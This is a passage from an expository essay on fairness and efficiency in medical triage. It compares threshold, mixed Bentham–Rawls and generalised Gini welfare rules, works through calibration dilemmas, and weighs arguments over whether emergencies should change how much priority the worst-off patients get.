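Chen and Hooker's repair replaces the single formula with a sequence of them. The planner first maximises the Hooker–Williams score, but keeps only the lowest utility from the answer. With that number fixed, the planner chooses the second-lowest utility by maximising a new function, then the third-lowest, and so on. At step k the function is

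(n − k + 1) × (k-th lowest utility) + the amounts by which that person and everyone better off exceed the minimum plus Δ

The weight on the person being considered falls by one at each step, because each person is less disadvantaged than the last. When the next person is more than Δ above the lowest, the planner stops and maximises the total for everyone who remains.

In the three-patient example, the lowest chance is 0.1 under both options. At the second step, (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) scores 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, because the best-off patient is 0.2 above the limit of 0.3. The alternative, (0.1, 0.3, 0.3), scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the planner now prefers the transfer. This procedure is utilitarian if Δ is zero and gives leximin, which Chen and Hooker call leximax, if Δ is large enough.

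McElfresh and Dickerson's earlier method, designed for kidney exchange in 2018, combines total benefit with leximin but requires patients to be ranked in advance. Chen and Hooker point out that many applications have no such ranking. Their own procedure doesn't need one, but it does not change the decision about the two ventilator patients. Because only one patient is above the minimum, the first step decides who gets the ventilator. The stronger patient still gets it in normal times and the weaker one in the disaster.

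### A fixed sum

A simpler formula adds the total to some multiple of the minimum:

W = total + a × minimum

Economists call this a mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion, after Rawls and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado and Ngo Van Long used the name in the title of a 2009 paper on fairness between generations.

Treating the stronger patient scores 1.3 + 0.3a and treating the weaker one scores 1.1 + 0.5a, so the options tie when a is 1. The weaker patient gets the ventilator if a is larger, and the stronger patient gets it if a is smaller. The formula has no trigger, so the same patient gets the ventilator in the disaster as in normal times, as with any fixed set of weights.

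Using the total instead of the average prevents a healthy bystander from changing the choice of patient, which can happen under the gradual rule. A third person who is certain to survive either way adds 1 to both scores, so the choice stays the same. A third patient who is sicker than the other two can still change the choice, as under the gradual rule.

Hooker and Williams reject this formula because they see no way to justify or interpret a particular multiple. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object for the same reason to a version with percentage weights. The objection seems weak, because a multiple is no harder to explain to a committee than a limit of 5.6 quality-adjusted years. If a is 1, the worst-off person counts twice, and if a is 2, they count three times. Hooker and Williams admit that the level of Δ is a matter of judgement,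 and they leave justifying it on principle to later work.

### Calibration dilemmas

All these formulas are meant as a middle position between utilitarianism and leximin. Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, argue that such a position is harder to hold than it seems. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that prioritarians must "simply use our judgement" about how much priority to give. Nebel and Stefánsson adapt a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about small and large gambles to show that reasonable judgements about small differences in well-being can commit a planner to extreme ones about large differences.

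Their first result covers sums of transformed utilities in which the same gain never counts for more at a higher level of well-being than at a lower one. Suppose two people have the same well-being, w, and the planner could give one of them 1 unit by taking 0.5 from the other. If the planner would refuse at every w, the extreme conclusion follows in a few steps.

Let V be the moral value of the half unit from 99.5 to 100. Because the planner refuses the trade at 100, the unit from 100 to 101 is worth less than V. The planner also refuses the trade at 101, so the unit from 101 to 102 is worth less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101. That half unit is worth at most half as much as the whole unit from 100 to 101, so the unit from 101 to 102 is worth less than V/2. By the same reasoning, the next unit is worth less than V/4, and so on. All the units above 100 together are therefore worth less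 than 2V, but the unit from 99 to 100 is worth at least 2V. If both people are at 100, taking one unit from one of them is therefore worse than denying the other a gain of any size.

Weaker judgements lead to similar results. If the planner would refuse, at every level, to take 0.9 units from one person to give the other 1, then no gain to one can justify taking 8 from the other. Limiting the judgement to people who are not yet very well off makes little difference. A planner who refuses to take 0.75 units from one person to give the other 1, but only at levels up to 100, must still prefer a population in which everyone is at 75 to one in which half are at 55 and half are at 1.67 million.

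Nebel and Stefánsson point out that the same arithmetic applies to utilitarians who oppose unequal wealth only because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Suppose that such a utilitarian would rather leave two equally wealthy people as they are than take $500 from one to give the other $1,000, at every level of wealth up to $100,000. The utilitarian must then prefer both people having $75,000 to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion.

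This result applies to two sums that favoured the weaker ventilator patient in normal times. Under −1/u, no gain to one of two equally well-off people can make up for halving the other's utility. Under −e^(−3u), which also gave the ventilator to the stronger patient in the disaster, the planner would refuse to take 8 percentage points from one of two equally well-off patients to give the other 10, and it follows that no gain to the other could justify taking 24.

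But survival chances cannot exceed 100%, so the objection is much weaker in triage. If both patients have a 50% chance, neither can gain more than 50 points. Under −e^(−3u), the planner would give one patient that gain as long as the other lost no more than about 19 points. Many people would find that reasonable. The dilemma is more serious for a planner who counts income or years of life, because the possible gains are much larger.

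### Which formulas escape

Nebel and Stefánsson prove a second result for generalised Gini rules, which give each person a fixed weight according to their rank, with at least as much weight for a worse-off person as for a better-off one. These rules avoid the first dilemma but face another in large populations. Suppose there are 10,000 people and, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, the planner would sometimes refuse to take 0.9 units from the worse-off person to give the better-off person 1. Each person's weight must then be less than nine tenths of the weight on the person just below them. Over thousands of ranks, the weights shrink almost to nothing, so the planner must prefer equality to an outcome in which half the people lose 2 units and the other half gain more than 10²²⁹.

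The mixed Bentham–Rawls sum is a generalised Gini rule, but it doesn't lead to this conclusion. It gives extra weight only to the worst-off person, so the planner would take 0.9 units from the 500th person to give 1 to the 501st. The gradual rule avoids the conclusion for the same reason. However, neither rule gives any weight to inequality among everyone except the worst-off, which many egalitarians would find hard to accept.

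Increasing fans also avoid the first dilemma, because the ratio of gain to loss they require for a move away from equal utilities is the same for small and large changes. Under the gradual rule, for example, the ratio at equal chances of 0.4 is about 2.3, which rules out taking 9 points to give 10 but allows taking 16 to give 40. This property is closely tied to mixing invariance, which was hard to defend on ethical grounds. The second dilemma can still arise for some fans, because a fan may use weights that fall by a tenth from each rank to the next.

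The Hooker–Williams threshold rule lies outside both theorems. For two people who start out equal, it matches crisis triage and gives the combination of judgements that Nebel and Stefánsson want. If Δ is one unit, the planner refuses to take 0.9 from one person to give the other 1, because the net gain of 0.1 is smaller than Δ, but accepts taking 8 to give 10, because the net gain of 2 is larger. However, the rule has the extreme implication. The second Williams–Cookson rule, which also uses a threshold, avoids that implication but reverses the crisis triage judgements. Starting from equality, the planner accepts any net gain when the loss is small, but no gain can make up for a loss of more than half of Δ.

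Nebel and Stefánsson test a less separable rule, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. In their example with four people, a planner using this rule who would refuse to take 0.99 units from one of the two worst-off to give 1 unit to the other must also refuse to take 1 unit from each of two people to give a million to each of the other two. They do not claim to have covered every possible theory, and they leave open whether some other egalitarian rule could avoid the problem.

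Nebel and Stefánsson see three ways to respond. A planner can look for a different theory, accept the extreme conclusions, or give up the small-scale judgements that led to them. They hope for a different theory but are pessimistic about finding one. They would be inclined to bet on utilitarianism if the small-scale judgements turned out to be mistaken.

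## Whether an emergency justifies a different criterion

To choose among these formulas, a planner must first decide whether an emergency should change how much the worst-off count. Some writers think it should, because a doctor's duties are different in a disaster. Utilitarians answer that the aim is always the same and only the facts change. Others think hospitals should keep favouring the worst-off, or giving everyone an equal chance, even when more people die as a result.

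### From the patient to the population

The usual case for a new criterion starts from the doctor's duty. In normal times, a doctor owes each patient the best care available. Wang (2022), quoted by Echenique and colleagues, writes that in a pandemic "physicians' duty is primarily to improve and safeguard population health". If serving a population means doing it as much good as possible, doctors should save as many people as they can. The British Medical Association similarly advised in 2020 that decisions about individual needs "will give way to decisions about how to maximise overall benefit" (quoted in Küçükuncular 2026, *Refined utilitarianism in practice*).

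Wang's premise may overstate the change. Under the American Medical Association's code, a doctor's responsibility to the patient is paramount, and in a public health emergency the welfare of the population counterbalances that responsibility but does not replace it. Aacharya and colleagues add that emergency staff still meet patients face to face, including some they may be unable to help. Under New York's guidelines, a triage officer makes the decision, which spares the patient's own doctor this conflict.

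An official could also serve a population without maximising its total benefit, for example by protecting its weakest members. McCullough, in *In Response to COVID-19 Pandemic Physicians Already Know What to Do*, quotes a framework from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, that includes promoting equality and sharing risks equitably among the duties to the public.

A defender of Wang's view can reply that, before anyone fell ill, the people of the city would choose the rule that saves the most lives. Suppose each of them is equally likely to become the weaker or the stronger of the two ventilator patients. Each then has a 65% chance of survival if the hospital treats the stronger patient and a 55% chance if it treats the weaker. But this reasoning also applies on an ordinary day, so it supports a permanent utilitarian rule and gives no reason to change rules in a crisis.

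The duty to the individual also doesn't explain the ordinary rule, "sickest first", which is already a rule for a group. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator owes both the best care, and that duty doesn't determine which of them gets the ventilator. Officials serve populations in normal times as well. In England, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should fund generally approves those that cost less than about £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year. The contrast between patient and population is therefore partly a contrast between the jobs of doctors and officials, which exist side by side all year.

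### Survival and comfort

Echenique and colleagues instead justify the shift by arguing that inequality is tolerable for survival but not in abundance. Their argument needs three premises: that people who lose out from an inequality have a complaint, that the complaint is weaker if the inequality keeps others alive than if it makes them more comfortable, and that inequality keeps people alive in a crisis.

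These premises are plausible for food or income, but with ventilators, survival is at stake in normal times too. At the original chances of 30% and 50%, treating the stronger patient in each of a hundred pairs saves 20 more people than treating the weaker. Once the disaster has halved the chances, it saves ten more. Inequality therefore buys more survival before the disaster than after it. (The loss to the lowest chance halves as well, from 20 percentage points to ten.)

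A defender could say that the complaint depends on what society can afford. A rich country that passes over its weakest patients when it could have bought another ventilator treats them as not worth the expense, but a country in the middle of an earthquake can't buy another one. This is a better argument, but it makes the weights depend on whether society could have avoided the shortage. Aggregate welfare is a poor measure of that because it can be low without any shortage.

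*Operative public values as a tool for healthcare decisions* (Cordeiro-Rodrigues, 2022) places pandemics under "emergency ethics", in which doctors, like soldiers, must act quickly and without all the facts. This comparison with war justifies faster procedures, but it doesn't by itself justify a different criterion, because doctors can pursue any aim quickly.

Changing the criterion also means treating similar patients differently depending on when they arrive. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, defend temporal neutrality, the principle that a patient's arrival time should not affect whether they get treatment. They use it against first come, first served, but it also counts against a rule under which a weak patient gets the ventilator on Monday and an identical patient doesn't on Tuesday, after the governor has declared an emergency. A fan softens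 the problem by changing the weights gradually. Its defenders would add that Tuesday's patient is in a different situation because society is worse off, but the dispute is over whether that difference is relevant to the patient's claim.

### One aim and different facts

The main alternative to changing the criterion in an emergency is to keep a fixed criterion that produces different rules as circumstances change. Savulescu and colleagues describe a utilitarian version, in which the purpose stays the same but the rules become stricter as supplies shrink. They do not claim that utilitarianism is the only theory that matters. Doctors begin with patients who have a high chance of survival and need treatment for a short time. If there are enough ventilators for everyone with at least a moderate chance of survival, doctors need no other criteria. If there are too few, they also consider how long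 and how well patients would live afterwards. Under severe pressure, a health system might ventilate only patients likely to survive for at least five years with a normal quality of life.

Savulescu and colleagues use the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking to explain why hospitals should follow such rules instead of calculating the best choice for every patient. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules such as "don't steal", which usually work well and save time. At the critical level, they reflect calmly on all the facts and choose whatever would do the most good.

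Savulescu and colleagues put emergency triage at the intuitive level, because doctors in a crowded department have no time to reflect. Küçükuncular does nearly the reverse, linking everyday medicine with intuitive rules and catastrophes with the higher-level principle of saving the most lives. The two accounts are compatible if officials do the critical thinking in advance and write one set of simple rules for ordinary days and another for disasters, so that doctors can follow whichever set is in force.

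Küçükuncular calls this kind of theory refined utilitarianism and argues that it is the best interpretation of how the NHS works. On this view, institutions should adopt the rules that would produce the most welfare over time, where welfare includes public trust as well as health. They should have separate codes for routine and crisis conditions. People must be able to endorse the rules after open and well-informed debate, and both codes prohibit some practices, such as direct discrimination.

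On this view, a utilitarian can put the sickest first even when treating someone else would bring a larger health benefit. In one of Küçükuncular's examples, treating a critically ill patient yields five quality-adjusted life years and treating a moderately ill one yields six. A hospital that always chose the second patient would gain one quality-adjusted life year each time, but people might stop trusting it to help them when they were in most danger.

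An invented example shows how trust could produce the triage pattern. Suppose that favouring weaker patients persuades people to seek help earlier, which saves five lives a year. In an ordinary year, the hospital has ten conflicts like the one between the two ventilator patients. Treating the weaker patient loses 0.2 lives each time, or two in all, so the policy saves three lives on balance. In the disaster, each conflict loses only 0.1 lives, but there are 1,000 of them, so the policy loses 100 lives. Unless the benefit of trust has grown twentyfold, a utilitarian should now treat the stronger patients. The planner has switched without changing any welfare weights, so this account does not need a function that depends on welfare.

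The weakness of the appeal to trust is that nobody in this debate has measured the benefit of trust. Küçükuncular acknowledges that studying documents and arguments cannot measure welfare directly. Without a measurement, a utilitarian can defend almost any popular rule by saying that people would lose trust if hospitals didn't follow it. Cordeiro-Rodrigues also appeals to trust, but concludes that hospitals should consider patients' social value, because the public would understand prioritizing a country's chief medical adviser better than choosing between a patient with diabetes and one with cancer.

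Another objection, a moral one, is that if weaker patients come first only because this reassures the public, they lose their priority once the public stops caring about it. Küçükuncular accepts that refined utilitarianism gives the worse-off no intrinsic priority and sees this as its main difference from prioritarianism. Savulescu and colleagues reply in part to the related charge that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. They suggest that a planner could compare only similar goods, such as one life with another, so that many small benefits never outweigh a death. But this restriction doesn't help the weaker of two ventilator patients, because both their lives are at stake.

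A different argument for a constant standard comes from medical law. Bioethics Today's *Standard Racism* gives the example of a doctor who treats a sick passenger on a plane. The standard of care is what a reasonably prudent doctor would do with the equipment on board, so there is no need for a separate standard for planes. The example shows that one standard can require less when there is less to work with, but not which of two passengers the doctor should treat first.

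A fixed aim and a changing one can lead to different choices when society's welfare changes but the consequences of each choice do not. Suppose an earthquake strikes a distant part of the country without affecting a hospital's patients or supplies. The hospital has one ventilator for the two patients with 30% and 50% chances of survival, and nobody outside will learn which one it treats. A utilitarian treats the stronger patient whether or not the earthquake happens. A planner whose weights depend on the whole country's welfare has a reason to give the weaker patient less priority after the earthquake. Yet the earthquake, like the bystander's health in the earlier examples, seems to have no bearing on either patient's claim. Someone who agrees must either limit aggregate welfare to the people the decision affects or give up the idea that welfare itself should change the criterion.

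### Keeping priority for the worst-off

Prioritarians can accept that an emergency changes the facts and still reject the utilitarian aim. On their view, a patient is no better off because thousands of others are also ill, so the patient should still get extra weight during the crisis. Under the State of Minnesota's framework for a catastrophic health event, officials must balance protecting health against respecting individuals and groups, and against fairness. Fairness therefore remains a separate aim during a catastrophe, though the requirement to "balance" leaves open how many lives may be lost for its sake.

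Savulescu and colleagues make the strongest case against this view. They argue that someone suffers or dies unnecessarily whenever a hospital doesn't choose the option that does the most good. If the hospital treats the weaker patient in each of a hundred pairs, 20 more people die, and they have claims too. A prioritarian can reply that the worse-off get extra weight, not absolute priority, so a large enough benefit to others still outweighs a benefit to them. Some prioritarian calculations even favour the stronger patient once everyone's chances have fallen, as the one based on −e^(−3u) did. A person can therefore keep the same prioritarian principle in all circumstances and still follow the triage guidance.

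The disability-rights argument is that not everyone would agree in advance to save the most lives. The expectation of agreement assumes that nobody knows whether they will be the weaker or the stronger patient, but many people with chronic illnesses or disabilities do know. Someone who is certain to be the weaker patient has a 30% chance of survival if the hospital treats the stronger one and a 60% chance if it treats the weaker, so the average of 65% for the two patients is no reason for that person to accept the utilitarian rule.

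In March 2020, the civil rights office of the US health department warned that the law protects the equal dignity of every life from "ruthless utilitarianism". *The New York Times* had reported that some states had plans under which hospitals should not offer ventilators to people above a certain age or with conditions such as severe intellectual disability. The office objected to decisions based on stereotypes, quality of life or a person's supposed worth. A hospital could avoid all of these and still try to save the most lives by judging each patient's chance of survival. Protecting disabled patients whose chances really are lower requires a stronger principle, such as giving them extra weight or an equal chance of treatment.

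Utilitarians disagree about how firm the protection against discrimination should be. Küçükuncular would always ban direct discrimination, arguing that a health system that allowed it would lose the public's trust. Savulescu and colleagues think that discrimination may be proportionate if enough lives are at stake and there is no alternative. On their view, disabled people have less protection as an emergency gets worse. This resembles a change of criterion, which a fixed utilitarian aim was meant to make unnecessary.

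Both sides also appeal to history. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* (Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger, 2026) describes early military triage as a way to preserve manpower first and the soldiers' health second. Robert Baker and Martin Strosberg read the history as egalitarian, since Napoleon's surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. But a surgeon who only wanted to save as many soldiers as possible could have followed the same rule when the badly wounded would die without immediate help and the others could wait.

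### Who is worst off

Someone who wants to keep priority for the worst-off has to say what makes a person badly off. Suppose that three patients need the last intensive care bed, and that any of them who survives will live to 80. (The numbers are invented.)

| Patient's age | Condition tonight | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance with the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | struggling hardest to breathe | 50% | 90% |
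| 60 | comfortable but slowly getting worse | 10% | 30% |
| 20 | moderately breathless | 40% | 70% |

Each patient comes first under a different meaning of "worst-off". The 70-year-old is worst off now, the 60-year-old has the worst prospects without treatment, and the 20-year-old has lived the fewest years.

Whether the criteria conflict also depends on what "worst-off" means. The 70-year-old is in the worst condition, and the bed raises their chance of survival by 40 percentage points, more than anyone else's, so treating them also saves the most lives on average. Choosing by prospects or age would save fewer. If the aim is to save years of life, the 20-year-old comes first, with an expected gain of 18 years against four for each of the others, so giving priority to the person who has lived the fewest years also maximises the total.

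Emergency departments mostly assess patients by their present condition. In the Manchester system, staff look for a threat to life, bleeding, pain, reduced consciousness, abnormal temperature and sudden onset, without assuming a diagnosis. Echenique and colleagues instead use chances of survival. A hospital that moves from "sickest first" to "most likely to survive" may be changing both what it measures and how much weight it gives the worst-off. If so, a formula that changes only the weights describes only part of the change.

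How badly off someone has been over a lifetime depends on more than how long they have lived. Cordeiro-Rodrigues argues, much as Biddison did, that survival chances already reflect class and ethnicity, so the patient with the worse prognosis may have been worse off for decades. This is a reason to consider more than current survival chances, but doctors would need to know a patient's life history and decide how much it should count. Cordeiro-Rodrigues proposes including social value, which would give people convicted of serious crimes lower priority and so move further from the idea that need gives a patient a claim to treatment.

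### Equal chances

A lottery avoids the question of who is worst off. The philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one person or five need not save the five, and could toss a coin to give each person the same chance. On this view, each person stands to lose their own life, and adding up the losses ignores that they belong to different people.

Tossing a coin to choose between saving one person and saving five saves three people on average, while always saving the larger group saves five. When the choice is between one person and fifty, the coin toss saves 25.5 on average instead of 50. Taurek's followers can answer that comparing these averages assumes the disputed point that lives can be added up across people. Many others will find the second case a good reason to consider how many people can be saved.

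The loss is smaller when the choice is between two patients. For each hundred pairs with chances of 30% and 50%, if a fair coin decides, 120 people survive on average, ten fewer than if the stronger patient is always treated. A weighted lottery could still give the weaker patient some hope of treatment, while making each patient's chance of winning proportional to how much they would gain. The stronger patient gains 50 percentage points and the weaker gains 30, so the stronger would win five times out of eight, and 122.5 people would survive on average.

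Giving every patient an equal chance would also depart from normal practice, since emergency departments treat a haemorrhage before a sprained ankle. Supporters of lotteries and supporters of "sickest first" both oppose the crisis rules, but for different reasons, and they also oppose each other's rules. Küçükuncular supports lotteries only between patients with equal claims, where a fair draw does not reduce the number of lives saved. Britain's transplant service occasionally allocates an organ at random when two patients have virtually the same number of points.

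### What doctors and the public prefer

Seelig and colleagues interviewed 14 military and 12 civilian doctors in Germany about triage in combat, after mass casualty incidents and in pandemics. Both groups thought that triage should save as many people as possible and put the well-being of the group above that of the individual patient. One military doctor said that a better chance of survival should be the only deciding factor. All the doctors rejected social criteria, including those that Cordeiro-Rodrigues would allow.

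The doctors also thought that patients have less say over their treatment as resources become scarcer. This is evidence that doctors' ethical views depend on how scarce resources are, though it concerns consent, not the weight that the worst-off should get. Some doctors described pandemic triage as an extreme version of the rationing they do every day, which fits the idea of one constant aim better than a change of criterion. The interviews explored how doctors reason, and 26 people are too few to show how common each view is.

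Members of the public also favour total benefit in some hard choices. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey on intensive care beds for critically ill infants, in which people widely supported choosing the infant with the better chance of survival, a longer expected life or less disability. They also supported saving the greater number. But in setting priorities for health care generally, many people would give up some total benefit to help the severely ill, according to a 2009 review by Shah that Küçükuncular cites. Küçükuncular adds that surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic found strong support for prioritising patients more likely to survive.

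Together, these findings do not establish that people favour the severely ill in normal times and the likely survivors in a crisis, because people were answering different questions. A person may judge a health budget differently from a choice between two patients for one bed. To test for a shift, a researcher would have to offer the same people the same choice under normal and crisis conditions, which the interviews and the infant survey did not do.

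One such experiment could use the two ventilator patients. Participants would choose between them three times, first on an ordinary night with chances of 30% and 50%, then during a pandemic with the same chances, and finally on an ordinary night with both chances halved. A different choice in the pandemic would show that the emergency itself matters to people. If halving the chances changed their choice, that would show that their priorities depend on how well the patients are doing, as they do in the fan when it covers only those two patients.

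### Incentives to declare a crisis

A rule that takes effect when officials declare a crisis gives people reasons to hasten or delay the declaration. *Addressing Shortcomings in Contingency Standards of Care* notes that many states and hospital systems have no allocation rules for shortages that don't trigger crisis standards. A hospital in this position can improvise or press for a declaration, which would give its staff clear rules and legal protection. If it gets one too early, patients with poor prospects lose their priority while the hospital could still have treated them. Officials have a reason to delay if declaring a crisis would mean admitting that they failed to prepare. While they wait, doctors have to ration without agreed rules.

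A switch can also weaken the incentive to build capacity. Suppose that voters judge a governor by the welfare score for the two ventilator patients, using maximin in normal times and the average in an emergency. With one ventilator, the score in normal times is 0.5. Buying a second would raise the patients' chances to 60% and 100%, and the score to 0.6. Declaring an emergency instead would raise the score to 0.65 at no cost, so the governor does better by declaring one than by buying the ventilator. Under the gradual rule, the governor has no emergency to declare and can raise the score only by helping the patients. Buying the second ventilator raises it from 0.52 to 0.67.

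The gradual rule creates a subtler temptation to misreport, because somebody still has to estimate the patients' chances. A hospital that wanted to treat the stronger patient could report chances of 18% and 30% instead of 30% and 50%, and the rule would then favour that patient. Officials can reduce this risk by having outsiders check the hospital's estimates, much as Idaho's advisory committee reviewed whether hospitals had exhausted their other options.

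Savulescu and colleagues would hold governments responsible for shortages they could have foreseen and avoided, because utilitarians see no moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one. But a shortage doesn't prove neglect, because money spent on ventilators that stand idle for years could save lives elsewhere. Savulescu and colleagues mention an estimate that eradicating malaria by 2040 would cost up to $120 billion and could save 11 million lives. A government that had spent its money that well might still run out of ventilators in a pandemic.
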